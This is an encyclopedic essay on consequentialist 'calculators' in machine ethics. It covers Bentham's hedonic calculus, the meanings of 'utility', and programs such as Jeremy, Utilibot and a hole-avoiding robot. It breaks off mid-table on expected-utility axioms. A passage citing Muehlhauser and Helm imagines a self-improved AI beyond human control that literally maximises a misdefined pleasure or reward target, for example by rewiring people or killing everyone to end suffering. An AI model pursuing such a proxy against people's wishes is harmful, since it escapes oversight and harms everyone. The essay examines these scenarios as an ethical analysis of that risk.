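# Consequentialist calculators in AI: expected-utility and hedonic welfare functions and how they fail

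## What a consequentialist calculator is

A consequentialist calculator is a program that scores each available action by how good its predicted results are and picks the action with the highest score. A simple example is a care robot that scores "wake the patient for her medicine" at 6 and "let her sleep" at 4, and therefore wakes her. The score is a scalar, meaning a single number rather than a list of numbers or a structured description. Much of the dispute about such programs is over whether a scalar can represent everything that matters to a choice.

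In *Philosophical Concerns with Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson (2011) argue that a machine could compute ethics, and they cite act utilitarianism in support. This theory holds that the right act is the one likely to bring the greatest net good to everyone it affects. The idea of calculating ethics is older than computers. Anderson and Anderson credit the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham with seeing, in the eighteenth century, that the theory amounts to "moral arithmetic".

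Consequentialism, utilitarianism and hedonism are easily confused. Consequentialism is the view that the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, breaking a promise is then wrong because of its later effects on people, and having made the promise carries no weight of its own. Utilitarianism adds that the best outcome is the one with the most total welfare, where welfare means how well things go for one being. Hedonism is the view that welfare consists of pleasure and the absence of pain. A hedonist can be an egoist rather than a utilitarian, and many utilitarians reject hedonism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Act and Rule Utilitarianism* distinguishes utilitarians who identify welfare with pleasure, with satisfied desires, or with a list of things that are good for people whether or not they want them. Someone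 who thinks the survival of a rare orchid is good in itself, even if nobody ever enjoys it, may be a consequentialist without being a utilitarian.

### Bentham's list

Bentham held all three views, and he wrote down a method. Bentham (1789), in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, names seven circumstances that make a pleasure or pain count for more or less:

1. intensity, or how strong it is;
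2. duration, or how long it lasts;
3. certainty, or how likely it is to come about;
4. propinquity, or how soon it will come;
5. fecundity, the chance that more sensations of the same kind will follow it;
6. purity, the chance that sensations of the opposite kind will not follow it;
7. extent, the number of people it reaches.

Bentham adds that, strictly, fecundity and purity are properties of the act that causes a feeling, not of the feeling itself. To judge an act, the assessor starts with one of the people it most immediately affects, values each pleasure and pain it first produces for that person, then each later one, and subtracts the total pain from the total pleasure. The assessor does the same for everyone else concerned and adds up the results. If pleasure outweighs pain overall, the act has a good general tendency.

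Bentham wrote that nobody should expect this calculation to be "strictly pursued" before every moral judgement or every act of a legislature or court. He thought people should still keep it in view, and that their reasoning would be more exact the closer it came to the full calculation.

Bentham also gave no formula in that chapter. Lander University's teaching page *The Hedonistic Calculus* attempts one by multiplying intensity, duration, probability and a weight for nearness in time, but leaves purity and extent as questions for the student. Bentham's fullest instructions came in 1822, in his *Codification Proposal*. According to Warke's *A Reconstruction of Classical Utilitarianism* (2000), Bentham there combined duration with probability, discounted the result for delay at the going rate of interest, and conceded that intensity was "not susceptible of precise expression". Warke concludes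 that Bentham saw happiness as having a separate dimension for each kind of pleasure and pain, which people can weigh against each other only roughly, and never as a plain sum. This is somewhat at odds with the 1789 chapter, in which Bentham instructs the reader to sum all the values. But the concession about intensity is damaging on any reading, because the sum cannot be more exact than its weights. Programmers who later coded Bentham's list had to get those weights from another source.

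### Three claims that come apart

Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, treat utilitarianism as a combination of three separate claims. Consequentialism is the claim that one should choose acts by the states of affairs they lead to. Welfarism is the claim that how good a state of affairs is depends only on the welfare of the beings in it. Sum-ranking is the claim that one should compare the welfare in two states by adding up the welfare in each.

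Suppose a benefits office must choose between two plans. Plan X would leave Ann at a welfare level of 9 and Bob at 2. Plan Y would leave both at 5. Such a list of levels, one for each affected being, is a welfare profile. The totals are 11 and 10, so a utilitarian official adopts X. Now give up one claim at a time:

- Without sum-ranking, the official might rank the plans by their worst-off person and choose Y, since 5 is more than 2. Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, gives this as a rule that is welfarist without being utilitarian. (Economists often attribute it to the philosopher John Rawls, who in fact compared people's shares of basic goods and not their welfare.)
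- Without welfarism, the official could still go by outcomes and still add. Say that X involves opening Bob's private letters, and that she counts the intrusion as bad in itself, at minus 3, whether or not Bob ever learns of it. X now scores 8 and Y wins.
- Without consequentialism, she could agree that X leads to the better state of affairs and adopt Y anyway, because the office promised it to Bob.

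The last departure has a utilitarian version, called rule utilitarianism. As Broome explains in *Modern utilitarianism*, rule utilitarians hold that one should live by the rules that would most promote total welfare, even when breaking them on a particular occasion would do more good.

A consequentialist calculator need not be utilitarian. The official who looks only at the worst-off person and the official who assigns a negative value to opened letters could each leave the decision to a program that scores outcomes and picks the highest. The official who keeps her promise could do this only if she first found a way to include the promise in the description of the outcome.

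### The two meanings of "utility"

None of the three claims defines welfare. Bentham took it to be pleasure, and the economist W. S. Jevons brought that view into economics in the 1870s. In *The theory of political economy*, he repeats Bentham's first four circumstances as the starting point for measuring pleasure and pain. Economists of the early twentieth century defined welfare by preferences instead. According to Broome, they did so because the theory came out neater and because its defenders claimed that preferences, unlike pleasure, could be observed.

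The change is larger than it looks, partly because the word "satisfaction" is misleading. A preference is satisfied when the world turns out as the person wanted, which need not produce any feeling in them. In Broome's example, a parent may want her children to prosper after her death. If they do, her preference is satisfied, though she feels nothing.

In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) call the two notions "experienced utility", which is how good or bad something feels, and "decision utility", which is the weight an outcome has in someone's choices. They imagine a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. Every morning he has forgotten the shock, so he has no preference between them. The toasters therefore have equal decision utility for him, even though the one that shocks him has lower experienced utility.

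Evidence collected by Kahneman and colleagues suggests that people with intact memories don't reliably learn to choose what feels best, at least for episodes that last a while. In a Toronto hospital, colonoscopy patients reported their discomfort every sixty seconds and afterwards rated the total pain. The procedures lasted 23 minutes on average and varied a great deal, but the correlation between length and overall rating was only 0.03. The average of the worst moment and the final moments had a correlation of 0.67 with the overall rating. In a second study, with 682 patients, doctors left the instrument in place for about an extra minute for a randomly chosen half. The extra minute was mildly uncomfortable, but it improved the patients' ratings of the whole procedure. Duration is second on Bentham's list, yet it had little effect on how these patients rated their pain. A calculator that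 used such ratings would recommend the longer procedure, while one that added up discomfort minute by minute would recommend the shorter.

Economists, meanwhile, kept using "utility" in two senses, which Broome distinguishes in *Lessons from economics*. When economists judge how good a policy is for society, a person's "utility" is her good, or welfare. When they explain behaviour, it is the value of a function that represents her preferences, one that gives one thing a higher number than another exactly when she prefers it. This second definition doesn't imply that the thing with the higher number is better for her.

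Risk makes the confusion worse. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences among gambles obey certain axioms, one can assign each outcome a number, its utility, so that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. A gamble's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If these utilities also measure how well off she is, then a certain gain of one unit of welfare is exactly as good for her as an even chance of two units or none. Broome finds this implausible as a starting assumption, since risk to a person's welfare may itself be bad for her. He quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow, who noticed in 1951 that one could just as well square all the numbers and describe the same person as maximising the expected square root of the result. Both descriptions fit the same choices,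 so her choices alone cannot show which scale, if any, measures her welfare.

John Harsanyi, the most influential economist on the other side, thought the numbers do measure welfare. Broome thinks the word "utility" misled him, but grants that Harsanyi's work contains a much better argument for the same conclusion. It is safer to use "utility" for the number that a function assigns to an outcome, whatever the number represents. Delivery times and positions in a board game can have utilities in this sense. A program that maximises expected utility may therefore have nothing to do with pleasure or anybody's good.

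### Description, aggregation and choice

A consequentialist calculator works in three steps, whatever its numbers stand for. The description step includes certain facts about each option and leaves out the rest. The aggregation step combines those facts into a number. The choice step uses that number to select an action.

An example of Warke's is small enough to follow all the way through. Two friends, Ben and Geri, can visit an exhibition of photographs by Robert Mapplethorpe, some of whose work religious authorities have condemned, or a smaller one by Ansel Adams. The description consists of amounts of three feelings. Mapplethorpe offers 12 units of visual pleasure, 6 of the pleasure of company and 8 of pain at impiety. Adams offers 6, 6 and 0. To aggregate these, Warke multiplies each amount by a weight for how intensely the person responds. Ben's weights are 0.3, 1.2 and −0.5, and Geri,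 who does not mind impiety at all, has 0.2, 0.8 and 0. (Each set adds up to one, so that neither friend counts for more than the other.)

| | Mapplethorpe | Adams |
|---|---|---|
| Ben | 6.8 | 9 |
| Geri | 7.2 | 6 |
| Total | 14 | 15 |

The choice step returns Adams.

Each stage loses information. If Ben had promised Geri that she could pick this time, the description would have no place for that, and no later arithmetic could recover it. The totals of 14 and 15 do not show that the friends disagree, or that Geri is the one who gives way. The answer "Adams" does not show that the result was close, which matters here because Mapplethorpe would win by 14.2 to 13.5 if Ben's weights were 0.25, 1 and −0.25, which also add up to one. According to Warke, Bentham accepted for this reason that some comparisons have no determinate answer. A program that takes the maximum will return an answer anyway,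 unless its designer has specified when it should abstain.

Sen and Williams give a similar account of utilitarianism. Welfarism reduces everything about each person in a state of affairs to one number. Sum-ranking adds up the numbers, which loses both who the people are and how welfare is distributed among them. Consequentialism then extends this loss from states of affairs to acts, so someone who knows the total does not need to know "who is doing what to whom". Sen and Williams write that individual people then matter about as much as individual petrol tanks do in an estimate of national fuel consumption.

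Losing information is not in itself a fault. Sen and Williams observe that any moral principle can be seen as a requirement to exclude certain kinds of information. A judge, for example, should ignore a defendant's accent. They add that utilitarianism shares one failing, its neglect of people's personal attachments, with Kant's ethics, which is not a calculator. Most facts that a score does not count directly also affect somebody's welfare, and so affect the score. A critic therefore has to name a particular fact and show that it matters in a way, or to a degree, that its effects on the score do not capture. It also helps to identify the step at which the fact was lost, because a different rule for combining welfare levels could take account of Geri's disappointment but not of the promise.

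### A standard for acts or a way of choosing them

Bentham's remark that the process need not precede every judgement anticipates a distinction philosophers now treat as basic, between a criterion of right action, which states what makes an act right, and a decision procedure, which is a method for deciding what to do. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, argued that critics who complained that the theory was hard to apply in practice had confused the two. If nobody can work out the sum in time, that is a serious objection to the theory as a decision procedure, but the act with the best sum may still be the right one. Warke reports that H. L. A. Hart read Bentham this way, as offering a standard for evaluating conduct rather than a guide to it.

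Utilitarians have reasons not to calculate. Broome points out that if people kept promises only when a fresh calculation favoured it, nobody could rely on a promise, the institution would fail, and total welfare would fall. For this kind of reason, Hooker argues in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* that consequentialists should recommend a decision procedure in which rules dominate. He also thinks it can be problematic to recommend such rules and then deny them any part in what makes acts right.

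The best-known attempt to accommodate the split is R. M. Hare's. In his account, people follow simple principles that they learned in childhood and would break only with great repugnance, and in a "cool hour" they examine those principles by utilitarian reasoning. Sen and Williams doubt that this arrangement is stable, because they question whether someone can keep feeling that repugnance while regarding the principle as a mere device. They call this partly an empirical question. Because it concerns human psychology, it has less force against a designer who does the utilitarian reasoning herself and installs the resulting rules in a machine, which need not feel anything about them.

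A consequentialist calculator is a decision procedure that adds up the good and bad consequences of its options every time it chooses, which Bentham did not expect anyone to do. If it chooses badly because its forecasts are poor, the utilitarian criterion may still be true. Someone can believe that the right act is always the one with the best consequences and still have good reason not to build the calculator, because building it may have worse consequences than not building it.

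## Machines that add up pleasure and pain

A computer can instantly add up pleasures and pains as Bentham proposed, and since about 2004 researchers have designed several programs that calculate afresh for each choice. Roboticists had asked for such programs earlier. In *Towards the Ethical Robot*, Gips (1991) asked how free-ranging mobile robots ought to behave and what their top-level instructions should look like.

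The systems differ most in the description step, though none of them measures feelings directly. One program takes a user's guesses about pleasure, one design reads vital signs, one robot predicts collisions and falls, and one simulated rescue vehicle counts victims.

### Jeremy

The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientists Michael Anderson and Chris Armen wrote the simplest of these programs and called it Jeremy, evidently after Bentham. The Andersons' project site, Machine Ethics, dates it to a workshop in 2004. Jeremy implements hedonistic act utilitarianism, the theory that an act is right when no alternative would leave a better balance of pleasure over pain (Rosenqvist, 2020, *Hedonistic Act Utilitarianism*).

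In the program described in *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006), the user enters an action and the name of a person it affects. The user then rates how that person will feel on a five-step scale from "very pleasurable" to "very displeasurable", and says whether the feeling is very likely, somewhat likely or not very likely. The user repeats this for every affected person and every action. The program converts the pleasure ratings to 2, 1, 0, −1 or −2 and the likelihood ratings to 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. It multiplies each pleasure value by its likelihood, adds up the products for each action, and displays the action with the highest total. If two actions tie, it displays both, since the theory counts them as equally right.

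Duration, second on Bentham's list, is missing from these inputs. The Andersons include it when they state the algorithm in full, and suggest days as a unit:

Total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability), summed over everyone affected

This formula covers four of Bentham's seven circumstances: intensity, duration, certainty and extent. It ignores how soon a feeling will come, and it counts the chance of further pleasures or pains only if the user lists them as separate entries.

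Suppose a care robot uses the full formula to decide whether to remind a patient, Rosa, to take her medicine. A reminder has a 0.9 chance of mildly annoying her for a day and a 0.3 chance of making her feel much better for five days. If the robot stays silent, she has a 0.9 chance of being mildly content for a day and a 0.3 chance of feeling much worse for five days.

| | Mood | Health | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
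| Remind | −1 × 1 × 0.9 = −0.9 | +2 × 5 × 0.3 = +3.0 | +2.1 |
| Stay silent | +1 × 1 × 0.9 = +0.9 | −2 × 5 × 0.3 = −3.0 | −2.1 |

The robot reminds her. Now suppose that Rosa sulks, and that her annoyance or contentment would last five days instead of one. The mood entries become −4.5 and +4.5, the totals become −1.5 and +1.5, and the robot stays silent. The decision changes once the assumed length of the mood passes three and a third days, and two careful designers could easily choose lengths on opposite sides of that threshold.

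Jeremy's simpler screen has the same weakness. It has no field for duration, and a probability of 0.3 falls between two of its options, so the user has to pick whichever seems closer. If the user calls the health benefit "not very likely", reminding Rosa scores −0.8 + 0.4 = −0.4 and silence scores +0.4, so the program recommends silence. If the user calls it "somewhat likely", reminding her scores +0.2 and silence −0.2, so the program recommends the reminder.

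### Robots that forecast harm

A robot that works in someone's home cannot ask its owner to fill in a form before every action. In *The Utilibot Project*, Cloos (2005) proposed a robot that would take its data from sensors. Cloos did not build it, but the detailed design shows what a utilitarian robot would need besides a formula. One objection to such a robot is that nobody can compute all the consequences of an act for everybody. Cloos replies that a criterion of right action is different from a decision procedure. Utilitarianism supplies the criterion, and the robot uses the standard tools of decision theory as its procedure.

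The first version, Utilibot 1.0, would look after a single person, who wears a wireless monitor for heart rhythm, blood pressure, temperature, breathing and blood oxygen. Its software has four parts:

- The User Network estimates the person's state of health and the state likely to follow. It is a Bayesian network, meaning a set of variables linked by conditional probabilities, such as the probability of a stroke given high blood pressure.
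- The Environment Network does the same for hazards in the house, such as the probability of a fall given a wet floor.
- The Decision Network adds the actions available to the robot, such as making tea, and the utilities of their possible outcomes.
- The Planner treats all this as a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads from one state to others with known probabilities and each state carries a reward. From this it computes a policy, which is the best action for every state the robot might enter.

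The last part is there because harm often arrives several steps after the act that causes it. Spraying cleaning fluid on a worktop where someone has left fruit hurts nobody at the time. The harm comes when somebody eats the fruit, so Cloos would train the robot to link the spraying with a negative reward. In a medical emergency the robot would call an ambulance, give the person aspirin and oxygen, and send the readings ahead. (Cloos calls these actions non-threatening, but aspirin can worsen a stroke caused by bleeding, which a heart monitor cannot rule out.)

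The scale of utilities runs from −1000 for death to +1000 for optimal vital signs. A body temperature of 108°F, which Cloos treats as fatal, scores −1000, and one of 104°F might score −800. Cloos argues that the scale isn't arbitrary, because optimal blood pressure and the like are facts about the human species. That is true of the optimal values but not of the −800. A drastic treatment that killed 85 per cent of patients with the 104°F fever and restored the rest to perfect health would have an expected utility of −850 + 150 = −700. This is higher than −800, so the calculation would favour the treatment, as it would any such treatment with a risk of death below 90 per cent. The planner would also allow for the chance that the fever passes by itself, which makes this particular mistake less likely but doesn't justify the −800. Cloos's scale ranks the outcomes correctly, with fever between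 health and death, but a program that multiplies utilities by probabilities also needs the distances between them to be right.

Despite its name, Utilibot 1.0 neither adds up pleasure nor sums anything across people. Version 2.0 introduces pleasure and pain, partly through a health questionnaire. Only version 3.0 covers more than one person, and Cloos expects it to need game theory.

In *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014), Winfield, Blum and Liu describe a robot they built. It simulates itself and its surroundings, tries out its possible next moves in the simulation, and scores each move for danger from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). In their introductory example, the robot and a human are both near a hole, and the human is walking towards it.

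| Robot's move | Danger to robot | Danger to human |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

The robot chooses the move that is least dangerous for the human. If every move is equally safe for her, it chooses one that is safe for itself. Here it turns right and bumps into her before she can fall.

This rule keeps the two danger scores separate and gives the human's score strict priority. A program that added the columns would get 10, 20, 8 and 10, and would also turn right. But if the collision had carried a danger of 7 for the robot, the sum for turning right would be 11, and the program would protect the robot and let her fall. In the working version, however, Winfield and colleagues did score each possible destination by adding a pull towards the robot's goal and a stronger pull towards anyone in danger. The safety rule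 then took account of the danger to everyone.

They tested it with small wheeled robots in an arena of 220 by 180 centimetres, with a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. Other robots, which could not detect the hole, stood in for humans. Twice a second, a laptop could simulate about thirty possible moves, each ten seconds ahead. On its own, the robot avoided the hole every time. When one stand-in headed for the hole, the robot intercepted it every time. When two did so at once, the robot saved at least one in about 58 per cent of 33 runs. It saved both in 9 per cent of the runs and neither in about 40 per cent.

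The robot failed because of ties. In one of the failed runs, the scores favoured neither stand-in, and the robot tried to save both and missed both. When it succeeded, chance had usually helped, because small differences in starting position and timing led the simulation to detect danger to one stand-in before the other. A tie does no damage in Jeremy because a person reads the screen and picks, but a moving robot needs a rule for breaking ties and sticking to the result. The instruction to choose the highest score doesn't include one. Choosing a stand-in by coin toss and then ignoring the other would presumably have saved one every time, since the robot never failed when it had only one to save.

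In *On internal models part 2*, a blog post about the experiment, Winfield (2014) says the team does not claim the robot is ethical in any sense an ethicist would accept, only that minimally ethical robots could be useful. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, he argues that consequences are a practical place to start because a machine can estimate them by simulation, whereas it is much harder to see how to build a robot with an ethics of duty or virtue. Simulation was feasible in this arena because the programmers had entered the world model beforehand, the only hazard was a hole whose position they knew, and ten seconds of foresight were enough.

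A newer experiment compares a utilitarian program with rivals in a setting where consequences take longer to appear. Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, simulate a rescue vehicle on a grid of 20 by 20 cells with five victims, five hazard zones and a safe haven. A user assigns one victim to the vehicle. The vehicle holds two people, and any victim still waiting after 45 units of time is lost. The utilitarian version may leave its route for another victim within five cells if doing so raises this score:

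U = 100 × rescued + 50 × carrying − 100 × dead − hazard exposure − time

The formula has no term for pleasure. It also has no term for the assignment, so the person the user asked for counts the same as anyone else.

The experimenters ran five versions of the vehicle through the same 1,000 random scenarios, once with hazard zones that slowed it down and once with zones that were forbidden but cost no time. In the second condition, the versions brought in the assigned victim at these rates:

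| Version | Assigned victim rescued |
|---|---|
| Follows the assignment, ignores hazards and other victims | 100% |
| Utilitarian | 63.3% |
| Avoids hazards, ignores other victims | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian, but avoids hazards | 50.7% |
| Avoids hazards, helps others only if it can still reach the assigned victim | 81.1% |

When hazards caused delays, the utilitarian version had the lowest rate of all and entered hazard zones most often. The version in the last row, which Muñoz-Avila and colleagues call "dutiful", reached 81.2 per cent and rescued the most people on average.

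The utilitarian version's poor results seem to come from its short forecast, although Muñoz-Avila and colleagues conclude that they reveal the limits of purely utilitarian reasoning. The program compares its current score with its score just after picking up the extra victim. A detour of five ordinary steps loses 5 points and a new passenger adds 50, so the program accepts almost any detour. If the assigned victim's time runs out ten steps later, the forecast leaves out the 100-point loss, which a comparison of whole missions would have counted. The dutiful version's results support this explanation, because it saved more people in less time and so did better by the utilitarian formula's own standard. The experiment is good evidence that a rule about commitments can make up for a short forecast. It has little bearing on whether one should maximise the number of people saved, because the utilitarian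 version failed to do so.

### What the numbers measure

With a longer forecast, the rescue program would at least be adding up something countable, but Jeremy adds up feelings, so the numbers themselves are the problem. According to Lander University's teaching page, the major problem for Bentham's method is quantifying pleasure.

Intensity has no unit. Jeremy counts "very pleasurable" as exactly twice "somewhat pleasurable", a ratio not based on any observation of people's feelings. When Rosa's case was entered with an unlikely health benefit, the program recommended silence. If "very" had counted as 5 instead of 2, the reminder would have scored −0.8 + 1.0 = +0.2, and the program would have recommended it, as it would for any value above 4.

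It is also unclear what a unit of pleasure would measure. The philosopher Elijah Millgram points out that pleasure often comes with a sensation, but no particular sensation always accompanies it. Elation may bring light-headedness, butterflies in the stomach, or nothing special, and someone absorbed in a task may not notice that she is elated. If so, a sensor has no single sensation to detect, and a person's own report can miss the pleasure entirely. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) cites a review by Aldridge and Berridge that describes pleasure as a "gloss" that certain brain regions add to a sensation. That would explain how very different experiences can all be pleasant, and it gives researchers something to look for. To measure pleasure in units, they would still have to show that twice the activity in those regions means twice the pleasure.

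Designers use proxies. Vital signs are a poor proxy for pleasure, since a woman enjoying a steep walk has a racing pulse and a man under sedation may have excellent readings and feel nothing. (Cloos can reply that version 1.0 aims at health, not pleasure, and rests on a view of welfare as how fully a person is functioning.) Questionnaires come closer to feelings but depend on memory. In a study by Kahneman and colleagues, colonoscopy patients' ratings hardly reflected how long the discomfort had lasted, and duration was the entry that reversed the verdict about Rosa. Learned reward models replace the designer's numbers with scores fitted to human judgements, which are also proxies.

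Adding up several people's feelings is also difficult because the same rating may mean different things to different people. Suppose Rosa's husband Karl sleeps in the same room, and the reminder would wake him. The user rates this "very displeasurable" for a day, so Karl contributes −2 × 1 × 0.9 = −1.8 to the reminder and +1.8 to silence. With Rosa's original numbers, the reminder still wins, by +0.3 to −0.3. But Karl may feel everything twice as strongly as Rosa does. His entries should then be −3.6 and +3.6, the totals become −1.5 and +1.5, and silence wins. Their answers on a five-step scale cannot show whether he does, because each of them learned what "very" means from their own experience.

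Defining welfare by preferences does not remove the difficulty of comparing one person's welfare with another's. In *Formalizing preference utilitarianism in physical world models*, Oesterheld (2015) tries to define the total satisfaction of preferences in a simple artificial universe, where even which objects have preferences must be defined mathematically. He notes that if a function u represents someone's preferences, 2u represents them equally well but counts for twice as much in a sum, so the preferences alone don't determine how much weight each person gets. His formalisation makes this problem explicit, but he sets it aside. Hedonists have a slight advantage, because if pleasure is a feeling with a definite strength, there is a fact about whether one person suffers more than another. But nobody can check that fact, so a programmer cannot use it.

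One possible solution is to give everyone's scale the same end points. Oesterheld mentions that this can be done by restricting utilities to a range such as 0 to 1, and Jeremy does it in effect, since nobody can score above 2 or below −2. But if one person's worst experience is a dull headache and another's is agony, the two then count equally. Someone might defend this as fair because it gives everyone an equal say, but that would be a moral argument, and hedonistic utilitarianism requires a measurement of how much pleasure or pain each person feels.

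### Whether the data are a separate problem

The Andersons expected objections about data. They reply that getting the information is a challenge for AI research in general and can be separated from computing the right action once the information is available. A human utilitarian would need the same information, so the machine is at no special disadvantage. Anderson and colleagues also suggest that an ideal version of Jeremy might follow the theory better than people do, because it would do the arithmetic strictly, favour nobody, and consider all possible actions. A piece published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute makes the stronger claim that machines compute utility more reliably than humans ever could.

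This reply is partly correct. Rosa's nurse could watch her for a week to find out whether she stays annoyed for one day or five, and the formula would not have to change. Better sensors and longer simulations can also improve poor forecasts, as the rescue experiment suggests.

But the reply wrongly assumes that every input is a fact of this kind. Observation cannot show that "very" is worth 2, or that Karl's −2 should count the same as Rosa's. Somebody has to decide these things, and in the examples above the decision was enough to change the verdict. So whoever designs the scale does much of the ethics before the computation begins. This reduces the machine's advantages. Its arithmetic is strict, but its answers are rough because the categories are rough. It is impartial only among the people the user remembered to list, and it considers only the actions she typed in.

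The arithmetic is more useful when run backwards. The nurse can ask how long Rosa's annoyance would have to last before silence became the better choice, and the answer is more than three and a third days. If she has never seen Rosa stay cross past supper, she can go ahead with the reminder without knowing exactly how long the annoyance will last. If the tipping point lies in the middle of the plausible range, the total is not a reliable guide, and the calculator should leave the decision to the user. Jeremy displays only the winning action, so its user cannot see how close the result was.

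### Pleasure taken literally

Even if someone solved all these problems and a machine could measure everyone's pleasure exactly, pleasure might not be the right thing to add up.

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give a person any experience she wanted. She could feel that she was writing a great novel or making a friend while she floated in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. She would choose the experiences in advance, and once inside she would not suspect anything. If hedonism is true, and the machine's experiences are more pleasant than those of her ordinary life, she would be better off inside. Many people would still refuse. Nozick concluded from this that people want to do certain things, not just to have the experience of doing them.

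A calculator like Jeremy cannot take that refusal into account. If a user rates "plug in" as very pleasurable and "carry on as before" as somewhat pleasurable, with both very likely, the totals are 1.6 and 0.8, so the calculator recommends plugging in. If she added duration, the gap would widen with every year she expected to live.

Hedonists have several replies. One is that people still worry that the machine will break down, or about who will look after their children, even though the story rules out these problems. Another is that the refusal may come from attachment to the life one already has. Someone who learned that she had been in the machine all along, and that her real body lay in a bleak hospital, might well ask to stay, and it would be odd to conclude that she cares nothing for reality. Some hedonists accept the conclusion, and suggest that people who plugged in would have extraordinarily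 good lives and that the reluctance is irrational.

A more theoretical reply separates what is good in itself from what is good for its effects. The essay *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts* argues that certain conscious experiences are good or bad in themselves by definition, and that what is good in itself does not depend on its effects. A hedonist can add that real friendships normally bring a great deal of pleasure over a lifetime, so people learn to value them and continue to do so even when a thought experiment separates the friendship from the pleasure. This plausibly explains how people could come to prefer reality even if hedonism were true. The appeal to definition is less convincing, because someone who says that a real friend is better than a perfect imitation does not seem to be misusing the word "better". Together the replies weaken the refusal as evidence against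 hedonism, but they add little evidence for hedonism.

The person in Nozick's story may decline, but Muehlhauser and Helm consider a machine powerful enough to act without asking. They imagine a genie that has enormous power to rearrange the world and follows its instructions to the letter, without the common sense that humans bring to each other's requests. In fifty years it will demand a set of moral principles and then enforce them throughout the universe. They use the genie as an analogy for an AI that has improved itself far beyond human control.

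What such a machine would do if it maximised pleasure depends on how its programmers had defined pleasure:

- If they had defined it as the pleasure of humans, in terms of the brain's "gloss", the machine might use drugs or surgery to apply as much gloss as possible to every human sensation. It could also rewire people to get maximum pleasure from one experience that is cheap to supply, such as lying still on the ground.
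- If they had counted the pleasure of any mind, it might fill the space within its reach with tiny digital minds, each repeating the single most pleasant experience possible.
- If they had defined it as anything that functions as a reward signal, it might build trillions of minimal minds that each run their signal up to the highest number they can.

Changing the quantity does not obviously help. According to Muehlhauser and Helm, a machine that minimised human suffering would, it seems, painlessly kill everybody. One that maximised the satisfaction of desires might find it easier to change the desires than to satisfy them. (They do not reject every theory of this family, and end by recommending one based on idealised preferences.)

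They infer from people's dislike of such worlds that pleasure is not the only thing people value. A hedonist can accept this as a claim about psychology and deny that it bears on what is good. She might add that intuitions formed in small communities are a poor guide to a universe full of blissful minds, and that if those minds are all happy, the outcome is very good. This position is consistent, and some utilitarians would readily accept it. But it does not extend to the reward signals. A signal can be high without anyone feeling anything, and the hedonist should regard that result as worthless. If the programmers made this error in defining pleasure, the outcome would contain nothing she cares about. The error matters more the better the machine is at maximising, because the machine will find whatever scores highest under the definition its programmers wrote.

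A designer could instead instruct the machine to stop at an outcome that is good enough. That removes the pressure to go to extremes but doesn't exclude them, since a universe of tiny blissful minds is also good enough by this measure. Restricting the list of options is more effective. Jeremy will never recommend rewiring Rosa, because no user would enter that as an option. Utilibot 1.0 chooses only among mopping floors, making tea, and a few emergency measures. Muehlhauser and Helm's scenarios require a machine that searches very widely for its own options and has the power to carry them out. Their argument is weaker for systems that search less widely or have less power.

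### Why the Andersons gave up the theory

The Andersons gave up hedonistic act utilitarianism because they thought its answers conflicted with the intuitions of expert ethicists, not because of concerns about powerful machines or measurement. Anderson and colleagues required a theory of how people should act to be consistent, give an answer in every dilemma, be possible for people to follow, and agree with expert ethicists' intuitions. They thought hedonistic act utilitarianism met the first two requirements and could be made to meet the third.

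Their example is a case in which killing one person would save five. Jeremy's menus do not mention death, but a user could enter it as very displeasurable and rescue as very pleasurable, and rate both as very likely. Killing would then score −1.6 for the victim and +1.6 for each of the five, a total of +6.4, and refusing to kill would score −6.4. According to Anderson and colleagues, most ethicists think the killing would violate the victim's rights. The Andersons also object that the theory cannot account for what people deserve, because that depends on their past actions and the score counts only future feelings. They call John Stuart Mill's attempt to derive justice from utility heroic, but do not think it succeeded.

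A convinced utilitarian will reject the fourth test, because she sees no reason to judge the theory by ethicists' intuitions. She can also use Hare's account to explain those intuitions: people learn them because they work well in ordinary life, but they are not suited to unusual cases. This defense may save the theory, but it does little to make Jeremy usable, because the Andersons wanted to advise people such as health-care workers, and few hospitals would install a program that might recommend killing a patient for his organs.

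They thought that every theory with a single absolute principle fails, including consequentialism and Kant's theory, because obligations can conflict and one principle cannot account for all of them. In their article in the magazine Philosophy Now, *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, they make the milder observation that no such theory is generally accepted. They turned next to programs that weigh several duties, including duties to do good and to avoid harm. They kept part of Bentham's list, using intensity, duration and the number of people affected to determine how far an action satisfies or violates a duty. The user answers questions about the case, and the program turns the answers into a level from −2 to +2 for each duty.

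## Expected utility, its theorems and its trouble with small probabilities

Most designers of AI systems write a function that scores outcomes by how well the system has done its job, rather than by total pleasure. They then build or train the system to maximise the expected score. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma calls this the standard approach. Its usual justification is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem about rational preference.

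### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The theorem starts from one person's preferences among gambles. Write A ≻ B if she prefers A to B, and A ≿ B if she likes A at least as much as B. The expression pA + (1 − p)C stands for a gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give four axioms, which in this notation are:

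| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A ≿ B or B ≿ A | She can compare any two gambles |
| Transitivity | If A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C | Her preferences form a consistent order |
| Independence | If A ≻ B, then pA + (1 − p)C ≻ pB + (1 − p)C whenever 0 < p < 1 | Adding the same chance of a third thing to both gambles doesn't change which she prefers |
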